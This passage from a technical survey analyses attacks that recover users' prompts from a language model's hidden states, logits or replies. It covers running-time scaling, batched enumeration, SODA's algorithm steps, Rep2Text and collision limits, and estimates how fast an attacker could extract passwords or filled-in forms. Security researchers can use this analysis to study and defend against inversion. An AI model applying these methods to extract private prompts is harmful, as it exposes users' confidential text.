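Natural text took almost the same time per token at 20 tokens as at 100. Quadratic growth would have raised the total time from 28 seconds to 700 seconds.

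The spreads are also consistent with the total running time being a sum of separate times for each token. If those times were independent, a prompt five times as long would have a relative spread smaller by a factor of √5. The spread for 20 tokens is 128% of the mean, so the spread for 100 tokens should be 57%. The actual values for natural text are 62% and 65%. Some tokens take much longer than others, but these differences average out over a long prompt, so an attacker can predict its total time more accurately.

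We can't tell from these times whether SipIt stores the prefix. The random-order search took about 8 milliseconds per check, while the arithmetic for one GPT-2 token should take a graphics card well under a tenth of a millisecond. Most of the 8 milliseconds is probably fixed overhead from starting many small operations one after another. At 10 trillion operations per second, rerunning a 100-token prefix would take less than 2 milliseconds, which could be largely hidden by that overhead. Rerunning a prefix near GPT-2's limit of 1,024 tokens would take about 17 milliseconds, so a test at that length would show whether SipIt stores the prefix.

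Timings from different laboratories also vary for reasons unrelated to length. Słowikowski and Majewski measured 0.65 seconds per token with SipIt's code, less than half the original figure, but they used a different graphics card and different text.

### Random text is faster to recover

Random token sequences took 17% less time to recover than Wikipedia text and 27% less than WebText. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest that the hidden states of natural sentences lie close together in structured clusters, which makes the loss flatter and the gradients less useful. Random sequences would produce more isolated hidden states and clearer directions for the search.

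The individual tokens could also explain the difference. Most tokens in a random sequence are rare because they are drawn evenly from the vocabulary, while a sentence contains many common words like "the" and "of". If common words have more close neighbours in the embedding table, the search will try more wrong tokens before finding them, regardless of context. Shuffling the tokens of real sentences would test this. If the shuffled text took as long as the original, the tokens would be responsible rather than the sentence structure.

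If the reported spreads are standard deviations, the 22-second gap between random tokens and Wikipedia has a standard error of about 13 seconds and could be due to chance. The 40-second gap between random tokens and WebText is less likely to be chance. The 18-second gap between WebText and Wikipedia is about one standard error, so there is no good evidence that text from the training data takes longer.

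SipIt doesn't slow down on unpredictable text, unlike a search guided by a language model's predictions, which matters for recovering passwords and serial numbers.

### Depth has little effect

The cost model predicts that deeper layers take longer to invert, because each check and gradient step runs through more layers. A check at the last layer of GPT-2 Small takes 12 times as much computation as one at the first. Ranking the vocabulary takes the same amount at every depth, so the computation for a whole round should rise about fivefold.

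Nikolaou and colleagues measured a much smaller effect. For prompts of 20 to 200 tokens, the running time rose only slightly from the first layer to the last. They suggest that early layers probably need more rounds, while deep layers hold richer information that shortens the search.

A simpler explanation is that the software may do the same work for every layer. Common libraries can return the hidden states of all layers from one full run of the model. If the code runs the whole model and then picks out the layer it needs, a check takes the same time at any depth. Counting the candidates tried at each layer would show which explanation is right, because deeper layers should need fewer candidates only if the earlier one is correct.

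Dong and colleagues found the opposite pattern with Token Basis Selection. On Llama-2-7B, the search stopped improving after about 20,000 steps at layer 16 and about 30,000 steps at layer 24. Each step at layer 24 also takes 1.5 times as much arithmetic, so the whole search took about 2.25 times as much. Their method optimises different variables, so this doesn't contradict the result for SipIt, but it makes it unlikely that deeper layers shorten the search in general.

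### Vocabulary size

Nikolaou and colleagues ran two tests comparing Mistral-7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, with Llama-3.1-8B, whose vocabulary is about four times as large. In the first, they used 4-bit versions of the models and 50 prompts of ten tokens. In the second, they used the original weights and sentences that both tokenizers split into the same tokens.

| Model | Weights | Mean time per prompt | Vocabulary tried | Candidates per token |
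|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4-bit | 112 s | 0.19% | 61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4-bit | 549 s | 0.21% | 269 |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 73 s | 0.21% | 67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 345 s | 0.22% | 282 |

SipIt tried nearly the same share of the vocabulary in both models, so it tried about four times as many candidates in the model with the larger vocabulary. The share was possibly similar because both models' embeddings have 4,096 numbers. With four times as many tokens in that space, a proxy that stops a given distance from the true embedding would have about four times as many tokens closer to it than the true embedding is.

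The time rose by factors of 4.9 and 4.7, slightly more than the number of candidates did, so each candidate took 11% to 13% longer in Llama. Ranking a larger vocabulary probably accounts for some of this increase. If the number of candidates is proportional to |V| and SipIt ranks all |V| tokens for each one, the total ranking work grows with |V|². This quadratic growth has little effect here, because ranking makes up only about 2% of the arithmetic in Llama.

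The nearly constant share fits linear scaling, and the paper presents it as confirmation of that prediction. However, the theorem gives only an upper limit on the number of checks and doesn't predict the average. Two models are also too few to establish a trend, especially since they differ in training as well as vocabulary. GPT-2 may not follow the same rule, since the rough estimate of 40 to 50 candidates per token is only about 0.1% of its vocabulary.

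### Model size

Mistral 7B and Llama 8B have the same number of layers, with the same dimensions, and Llama's extra parameters come from its larger embedding tables. Comparing them is therefore a good way to test the effect of vocabulary size, but it gives almost no evidence about the effect of model size, N.

Comparing GPT-2 with Mistral gives a rough idea of the effect of model size. Mistral has 82 times as many weights in its layers, but SipIt took only eight times as long per token with the 4-bit version. Mistral's smaller vocabulary should reduce the number of candidates, while unpacking 4-bit weights takes extra time. The increase is probably small mainly because GPT-2 is too small to use a graphics card fully, so fixed overhead makes up most of its running time. Once a model is so large that arithmetic or reading weights from memory takes most of the time, the time per check should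 grow roughly in proportion to N.

The GPT-2 family would allow a cleaner test, because its four sizes share one vocabulary. The largest model has 48 layers, compared with 12 in the smallest, and its layers contain about 17 times as many weights in total. With the same number of candidates, the largest should take about 4 times as long per token if fixed overhead per layer dominates, and up to 17 times as long if arithmetic dominates.

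However, the number of candidates may change with model size. Słowikowski and Majewski expect the search to take longer on larger models mainly because each forward pass takes more computation, but they leave open whether choosing the right token becomes easier or harder. A larger model's longer embedding vectors might keep tokens further apart, or its embeddings might form denser clusters.

Results from Dong and colleagues suggest that a larger model isn't necessarily harder to search. With the same settings on mental-health questions, Token Basis Selection had a token F1 of 88.3 on Llama-3.3-70B and 78.5 on Llama-3-8B. They think the 70B model's wider hidden states may retain more information. The 70B model's standard error was 5.2 points, so the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

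They also report that attacking the 70B model took seven times as long and ten times as much memory as attacking a smaller model they call "7B". The 70B model has roughly nine or ten times as many parameters as their smaller Llama models, so running time grew a little less than in proportion to model size. Memory may be the more serious obstacle for an attacker, who can wait for a slow search to finish but needs more hardware or a different method if the search doesn't fit in memory.

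### Whether gradients are needed for speed

SipIt took 28 seconds to recover a 20-token prompt, while checking candidates in random order took 3,890 seconds. Both methods seem to have checked candidates one at a time in this test. At 8 milliseconds per check, the A100 graphics card performed about 21 billion useful operations per second. It can perform up to 19.5 trillion in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so the search used about 0.1% of its capacity.

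An attacker can use much more of that capacity by checking candidates in batches. All candidates at a position share a prefix and need the same weights, so the card can read the weights from memory once and apply them to hundreds of candidates. For Llama-3.1-8B, reading 14 gigabytes of 16-bit weights takes about 9 milliseconds on an A100, while the arithmetic for one candidate takes a small fraction of a millisecond, so checking a few dozen candidates together would take barely longer than checking one.

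The cost model gives a rough estimate of how long checking the whole vocabulary this way would take. The table below ignores attention and assumes speeds of 100 trillion operations per second, about a third of the A100's maximum in 16-bit arithmetic, and 10 trillion, about half its maximum in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The two middle rows are estimates, not measurements.

| | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3.1-8B |
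|---|---|---|
| Operations to check every token once | 8.5 trillion | 1.8 quadrillion |
| Estimated time at 100 trillion per second | 0.09 s | 18 s |
| Estimated time at 10 trillion per second | 0.9 s | 180 s |
| SipIt's measured time per token | 1.4 s | 55 s |

For GPT-2, batched enumeration should be faster at either speed than SipIt was in the original paper. It would take about 2 to 17 seconds to recover the 20-token prompts that took more than an hour with random order. At the lower speed, its estimated time per token is slightly longer than the 0.65 seconds Słowikowski and Majewski measured for SipIt, so its advantage depends on the hardware and the precision. For Llama, enumeration would take about a third as long as SipIt at the higher speed and about three times as long at the lower one.

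Checking the whole vocabulary also takes the same time for a password as for a sentence. It finds the nearest candidate at each position, so the rounding errors of 16-bit arithmetic matter less than they would with a strict tolerance. The main practical difficulty is that software could run out of memory on long prompts if it copies the prefix's keys and values separately for every candidate in a batch, so all the candidates should share one copy.

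Gradients still reduce the number of operations by a factor of about 160 on Llama, where SipIt checks 269 candidates per token instead of the whole vocabulary. SipIt loses most of this advantage in running time because it checks the candidates one at a time, with a gradient step before each. An attacker could instead take a few gradient steps and then check the nearest few hundred tokens in one batch. If none passed, the attacker could take more steps and check another batch, covering the whole vocabulary if necessary.

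Batching would also help a search guided by a language model's predictions. Luo and colleagues use batches of 256 in their attack on key-value caches. Thomas and colleagues needed about 100 candidates per token on ordinary prose, which would often fit into a single batch. The run that stores the prefix also produces the model's predictions with almost no extra computation. Guided search may therefore be the fastest exact method for ordinary text, while gradients may be more useful for unpredictable text in models too large for full enumeration. Testing all three methods with equally well-batched code would show whether this is right.

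### Joint methods on the largest models

Qu and colleagues attacked models of 65 to 70 billion parameters and rejected full enumeration as intractable. They give the compute it requires as O(|V|·T·C), where C is the compute needed to run the model. Their two-stage attack instead uses 2,000 gradient steps and about 20 candidates per position. Increasing the number of steps to as many as 5,000 improved accuracy little.

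Full enumeration takes about eight times as much computation as the two-stage attack, a smaller difference than calling it "intractable" would imply. Each gradient step takes about 4N operations per position, so the attack's 2,000 steps and 20 checks take about 8,000N. Checking all 32,000 tokens in Llama-65B's vocabulary takes 64,000N. If the attacker runs 60 layers on hardware that performs 100 trillion operations per second, full enumeration would take about 31 seconds per token and the two-stage attack about 4. A 100-token prompt would take 52 minutes with full enumeration and about 7 with the two-stage attack. The attacker would need more than one graphics card to hold the weights.

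Rerunning the prompt for every candidate would raise the estimate from 52 minutes to nearly two days. The paper may assume this, since it defines C as the computation needed to run the model and doesn't separate the prefix from the new token. It also assumes that the attacker can work offline, with no deadline and enough computing power. In that case, an hour for an exact recovery seems acceptable.

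The two-stage attack's list of candidates lacks the true token at about one position in ten. Searching the full vocabulary at only those positions would add about 80% to the attack's arithmetic.

Dong and colleagues use many more steps, 50,000 by default, and note that computation grows linearly with the number of steps. At the same depth, their method, Token Basis Selection, needs over 100 times as much arithmetic per token as SipIt does on Llama-3.1-8B. It can still finish sooner on a long prompt because each step updates every position at once. For their 4,112-token medical prompt, SipIt would need about 1.1 million sequential rounds, compared with 50,000 steps for Token Basis Selection.

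At 100 trillion operations per second, the joint search's 50,000 steps would take about nine hours for the 16 layers attacked. SipIt would take about two and a half days at its measured speed on Llama-3.1-8B. The joint search left more than 500 tokens wrong or missing, while SipIt should recover every token if the attacker has the right weights and accurate hidden states.

Some loss functions also use a lot of memory on long prompts. Dong and colleagues report that cosine distance needs memory proportional to the square of the prompt length T. That growth is avoidable, because an attacker can compare each hidden state only with the observed one at the same position, which takes T comparisons instead of T². The attention step can also need a T by T table, but software can compute attention in blocks without storing the whole table.

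## Recovery from the last hidden state alone

The last hidden state almost surely determines the prompt, but SipIt needs the hidden states at every position. Nikolaou and colleagues left recovery from the last state alone to future work. Published methods recover either very short prompts exactly or longer ones approximately.

### Why the search no longer splits by position

Suppose the prompt is "Look at the dog sitting on the floor" and the attacker has only the hidden state at "floor". The effect of "Look" on that state depends on the other seven tokens, so the attacker can test "Look" only as part of a complete guess. With all eight hidden states, the attacker could confirm "Look" by running that one token and comparing the result with the first hidden state.

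A ten-token GPT-2 prompt has about $10^{47}$ possibilities to guess from, while an attacker with every hidden state needs at most 10 × 50,257 = 502,570 checks. At 100 trillion operations per second, trying every two-token prompt on GPT-2 Small would take a little over an hour. Three-token prompts would take about seven years, and four-token prompts more than 300,000 years. The attacker doesn't know the prompt's length either, but trying shorter lengths first adds almost no time.

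Checking a complete guess still takes only one run of the model. Nikolaou and colleagues found that, at the last layer of a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-70B, the last hidden states of any two prompts they compared were at least 3.975 apart. The right prompt should therefore be easy to recognize if the attacker ever tries it.

The search is also easy if the attacker already knows most of the text. Suppose they know all of the message "The nurse moved the patient to ward … on Monday" except the ward number. If that number is one token, there are only |V| guesses, and the last hidden state is enough to find the right one. The number of guesses grows to $|V|^k$ with k unknown tokens, but forms and standard letters with one short blank are at risk even when the system exposes only a single vector.

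### Too few equations for a gradient search

An attacker can put a proxy embedding at every position and use gradients to reduce the error in the last hidden state:

$$\mathcal{L}(e_1,\dots,e_T)=\lVert h_T(e_1,\dots,e_T)-\hat h_T\rVert_2^2$$

Matching the last hidden state gives d equations in Td unknowns. For a ten-token prompt on GPT-2 Small, that is 768 equations in 7,680 unknowns. If the equations are independent, the proxies that match it exactly form a 6,912-dimensional surface, and almost none of them are the embeddings of real tokens.

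For example, suppose the vocabulary has three tokens with the one-number embeddings 0, 1 and 3, and the last hidden state of a two-token prompt is $e_1 + 4e_2$. All nine prompts give different values, so the map is injective. If the true prompt is (3, 1), the attacker observes 7. Gradient descent from (0, 0) stops at about (0.41, 1.65), which also gives 7. The nearest tokens are 0 and 1, so the attacker recovers (0, 1), which gives 4 instead of 7. Running the recovered prompt reveals the mistake but doesn't show which token to change. If the attacker also had the first hidden state, they could read $e_1 = 3$ from it directly.

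The closest gradient-based attempt at this problem is SODA, an algorithm presented in *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025). It searches for a whole prompt using logits, the scores a model turns into next-token probabilities. The model computes the logits by multiplying its normalised last hidden state by a matrix with |V| rows and d columns. Because |V| is much larger than d, the full set of logits normally determines the normalised state. Recovering a prompt from the logits of one output token is therefore nearly the same problem as recovering it from the last hidden state.

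SODA uses the softmax relaxation, which gives each position a score for every token. It works as follows:

1. Set all scores to zero, so every token has the same weight.
2. Use Adam to adjust the scores so that the model's logits move closer to the observed ones, then shrink all scores slightly towards zero.
3. Take the highest-scoring token at each position, run that prompt through the model, and stop if the output matches.
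4. Clear Adam's running averages at regular intervals, which briefly allows larger steps. After a longer interval without success, restart from random scores.

The shrinking in step 2 probably helps because a softmax search can get stuck once one wrong token has almost all the weight. SODA produced no false positives when it had logits because of the check in step 3.

Skapars and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 random token sequences of each length from one to ten, with up to 100,000 iterations per sequence. The table gives the exact-match rates for four of those lengths.

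| Model | Vocabulary | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 50,257 | 100.0% | 98.5% | 86.7% | 13.6% |
| GPT-2 Small | 50,257 | 99.3% | 93.7% | 29.4% | 0.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 99.7% | 92.2% | 32.9% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 151,936 | 93.2% | 67.4% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 151,936 | 93.8% | 42.4% | 2.9% | 0.0% |

Gradients clearly help, since SODA found the right five-token GPT-2 prompt 93.7% of the time within 100,000 iterations, out of about $3 \times 10^{23}$ possible prompts. Model size had little effect within the GPT-2 family, but both Qwen models, which have three times the vocabulary, were harder to invert.

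The paper's headline figure of 79.5% for inputs of up to ten tokens is an average over all ten lengths on TinyStories-33M, the easiest model, so it doesn't show how steeply success falls at the longest lengths. Skapars and colleagues also write that inversion doesn't get exponentially harder with length. The success rate does fall far more slowly than the number of possible prompts grows, but it gives little indication of how long the failed searches would have taken. On GPT-2 Small, the success rate drops from 93.7% at five tokens to 0.2% at ten. The longest natural text SODA recovered had 17 tokens and needed several restarts.

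A separate test on inputs of up to three tokens is the closest match to the last-state problem. With the full logits of one output token, SODA recovered 99.9% of the inputs within 1,000 iterations. Logits from more output tokens didn't improve this. With only the 100 highest logits of one token, SODA recovered 91.8%.

### How much a stored vector can hold

Lack of information can't explain why SODA fails at ten tokens. Choosing one token from GPT-2's vocabulary takes about 15.6 bits, so ten tokens take about 156 bits, while the hidden state's 768 16-bit numbers can hold 12,288. The size of the vector does limit recovery for much longer prompts.

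A hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits each, it occupies

$$4{,}096 \times 16 = 65{,}536 \text{ bits},$$

so there are at most $2^{65{,}536}$ different stored states. The vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, and $\log_2 128{,}256 \approx 16.97$, so there are about $2^{16.97\,T}$ prompts of T tokens. This is more than the number of stored states once

$$T > \frac{65{,}536}{16.97} \approx 3{,}862.$$

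From 3,863 tokens onwards, at least two prompts of the same length must therefore share a stored last state. Llama-3.1 accepts about 128,000 tokens. The same calculation gives these lengths for other formats:

| Stored last state | Bits | Length at which some prompts must collide |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 32-bit numbers | 24,576 | 1,574 tokens (above the model's limit of 1,024) |
| GPT-2 Small, 16-bit numbers | 12,288 | 787 tokens |
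| Llama-3.1-8B, 16-bit numbers | 65,536 | 3,863 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit numbers | 16,384 | 966 tokens |

Collisions are likely to start at shorter lengths than these. N prompts form about N²/2 pairs, so even if the states were spread evenly over all the available values, one would expect the first collision at about half these lengths. Real hidden states use only some of the available values, which lowers the length further.

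Beyond the limit, unique states quickly become rare. At 5,000 tokens, at most one Llama prompt in $2^{19{,}300}$ can have a unique stored state. But nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, and the calculation doesn't prove that two sensible documents of that length share a state. If ordinary text carried 3 bits per token, counting would guarantee that two ordinary texts share a state only at around 22,000 tokens.

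The collisions do not contradict the injectivity theorem, because they arise only when a computer rounds the hidden states, and the theorem applies to exact real numbers.

The limit also doesn't apply to an attacker who has the hidden states at every position, because each new token adds about 17 bits of unknown text but 65,536 bits of observed data. Once the attacker knows the prefix, they only have to use each vector to choose among 128,256 candidate tokens, however long the prompt is.

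### What the hardness results cover

For prompts well below the limit, the main obstacle is the search. Two results from complexity theory suggest that such searches can be very hard, but neither is about recovering a real prompt from a trained model.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, study a related task. Given a transformer and a set of questions with desired answers, they ask whether placing some prompt before each question can bring the model's loss on the answers down to a given level. The prompt's length must stay below a fixed power of the answers' length. They prove that this problem is NP-complete and that finding such a prompt is NP-hard, even with a single question and answer. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

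The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each containing three true-or-false variables or their negations, and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of values to the variables makes every clause true. Yu and colleagues convert any such formula into a transformer and a task for which a good prompt exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast method for finding prompts would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

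Duman Keles and Hegde (2023), in *On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models*, prove a more specific bound for networks with ReLU activations. They consider the problem of deciding whether any input of n numbers produces a given output exactly. They assume the strong exponential time hypothesis, an unproven but widely used assumption that no algorithm for k-SAT, the satisfiability problem with k variables per clause, is much faster in general than trying all $2^n$ assignments. If it holds, no algorithm can solve the inversion problem for every such network in $2^{(1-\epsilon)n}$ steps, for any fixed $\epsilon > 0$. They prove similar exponential bounds for finding an input whose output is only close to the given one.

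Their basic construction is short enough to check by hand. Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false, and the network has one hidden unit per clause. For the clause "A or not B or C", the unit computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(-A + B - C - 2).$$

If A and C are false and B is true, the clause fails and the unit gives 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1. Every other assignment makes the sum at most 0, so the unit gives 0. The next layer adds the units' outputs. Its output is 0 exactly when every clause holds, so deciding whether the network can produce 0 is the same as deciding whether the formula can be satisfied.

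Unlike the transformers that the injectivity theorem covers, this network sends many inputs to the same output, since every solution of the formula gives 0. Both proofs choose the weights to encode a difficult formula, and nothing suggests that training produces such weights. Most instances could still be easy, because the proofs cover only the worst case. Duman Keles and Hegde cite earlier proofs that gradient methods can invert some shallow networks with random weights in polynomial time. But those networks expand their input, so they provide more equations than unknowns, while the last hidden state provides far fewer equations than unknowns.

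The attacker also knows that a solution exists, an advantage that the decision problems don't allow for. This doesn't by itself make the solution easy to find, since an eavesdropper on an encrypted message also knows that a key exists. No theorem here shows that the last-state problem is hard for GPT-2 or Llama, and no known algorithm solves it efficiently. SODA's failures at ten tokens show the limits of one algorithm with a fixed number of steps.

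### Rep2Text

A trained inverter avoids the search by learning from examples what kind of text usually produces a given hidden state. *Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network, an adapter, to turn a single last hidden state into several vectors the size of token embeddings. A second language model receives these vectors with an instruction and writes out the text. In most experiments only the adapter learns, from 640,000 Wikipedia passages paired with their hidden states. Training takes about seven hours on two A100 graphics cards.

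The adapter normally produces as many vectors as the passage has tokens, and Zhao and colleagues train a separate one for each length. An attacker would therefore need to know or guess the prompt's length, which a single hidden state doesn't reveal directly.

ROUGE-1 scores how much the recovered text overlaps with the original in individual words, from 0 to 1, ignoring their order. BERTScore measures similarity of meaning, and another language model rates from 0 to 1 how well the recovered text preserves the topic.

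| Tokens | Model | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 16 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| 32 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| 64 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 16 | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| 128 | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| 256 | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

The inverter uses the hidden state rather than just writing plausible Wikipedia text. When Zhao and colleagues trained it on hidden states paired with unrelated 16-token passages, BERTScore fell from 0.78 to 0.40 and ROUGE-L from 0.47 to 0.08. The ROUGE-1 of 0.30 at 256 tokens is harder to interpret, because any two long English passages share many words like "the" and "of". The control used only short passages, so it doesn't show how much of that score is due to chance.

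The inverter recovered some passages of 8 and 16 tokens exactly, but it often changed names and numbers. A disambiguation page for the singer Rob James became one for the singer Mark Jones. In another case, the 37th Academy Awards became the 80th, and 18 films became 14. These errors protect privacy more than the ones Słowikowski and Majewski found with hidden states from every position, because those rarely affected names.

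Zhao and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy to an information bottleneck in the last hidden state, but a stored state can hold far more than the information in 16 Llama tokens (about 270 bits) or 256 tokens (about 4,350). By the injectivity theorem, the words the inverter fails to recover still affect the state, though perhaps only in its least significant digits. The scores measure how much this inverter can extract, so they are a lower limit on what the state contains.

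A more capable writer model doesn't seem to improve recovery. On hidden states from Mistral-7B, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.51 on ROUGE-1 and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.52. The model that produced the hidden states mattered more. With the best layer of each model, ROUGE-1 ranged from 0.46 for Llama-3.2-3B to 0.64 for Gemma-7B.

Zhao and colleagues also retrained Vec2Text for this problem. Without its correction step, it scored 0.38 on 32-token Wikipedia passages, compared with 0.41 for Rep2Text. Fifty rounds of correction left the score at 0.38, although correction had been the key to Vec2Text's success with sentence embeddings. Many embedding models learn to place similar texts close together, so the distance to the target vector shows whether a correction has helped. A language model's last hidden state is used to predict the next token, so a text with more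 of the right words may not have a state closer to the target. If so, any search would also find it harder to improve a partly correct guess.

### Working from the reply

An attacker who sees only the model's reply has much less information. In *PTP* (previous-token prediction), Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) train an inverse model to generate prompts backwards from a single reply, without the target's weights, logits or hidden states.

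The target model first writes a continuation for every token in its vocabulary. A new language model is then trained from scratch on these texts with their token order reversed, so it learns to predict each token from the ones that follow it in the original text. After brief further training on reversed pairs of prompts and replies, it can continue a reversed reply into a reversed prompt.

Many prompts can produce the same reply, so it is often impossible to identify the original. Suhail and colleagues therefore define success as finding a prompt that leads to a similar reply. They can test a candidate by giving it to the target model, but a matching reply doesn't prove that the candidate is the original prompt. A matching last hidden state would be much stronger evidence, at least for prompts short enough to avoid collisions after rounding.

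The output tokens alone contain much less information about the input than the logits do. For inputs of up to three tokens, SODA recovered 99.9% from the full logits of a single output token. Without logits, it recovered 0.7% from one output token and 16.7% from 100.

### Why a close guess doesn't solve the exact problem

Rep2Text and exact search fail in different ways. A trained inverter such as Rep2Text always returns an answer, at any length it has trained for, without a long search for each prompt. It learns which texts are likely for a given hidden state, so it does worse on unfamiliar material. With Mistral-7B, Rep2Text's token F1 was 0.26 on short clinical summaries, compared with 0.42 on Wikipedia, and it sometimes invented medical details with nothing in the output to mark them as wrong.

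Exact search needs no training examples, and it returns either a prompt that reproduces the hidden state or a failure. An attacker with the model's weights could also check whether Rep2Text's answer reproduces the hidden state.

The check would identify exact recoveries, but it would help repair the others only if they were almost right. If an inverter returned a 16-token Llama-3.1-8B prompt with one wrong token in an unknown place, there would be 16 × 128,256, or about two million, possible corrections. Trying them all would take about 40 minutes at 100 trillion operations per second. With two wrong tokens, the search would take about 50 years. Rep2Text typically gets about half of a 16-token passage wrong, which is too much to repair this way.

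Gradient search might reduce that work, since SODA can find several unknown tokens at once. An attacker could start SODA from the inverter's output instead of from equal scores. The search would still have to work out which of the inverter's tokens to keep, and the last hidden state can't be used to check each token separately.
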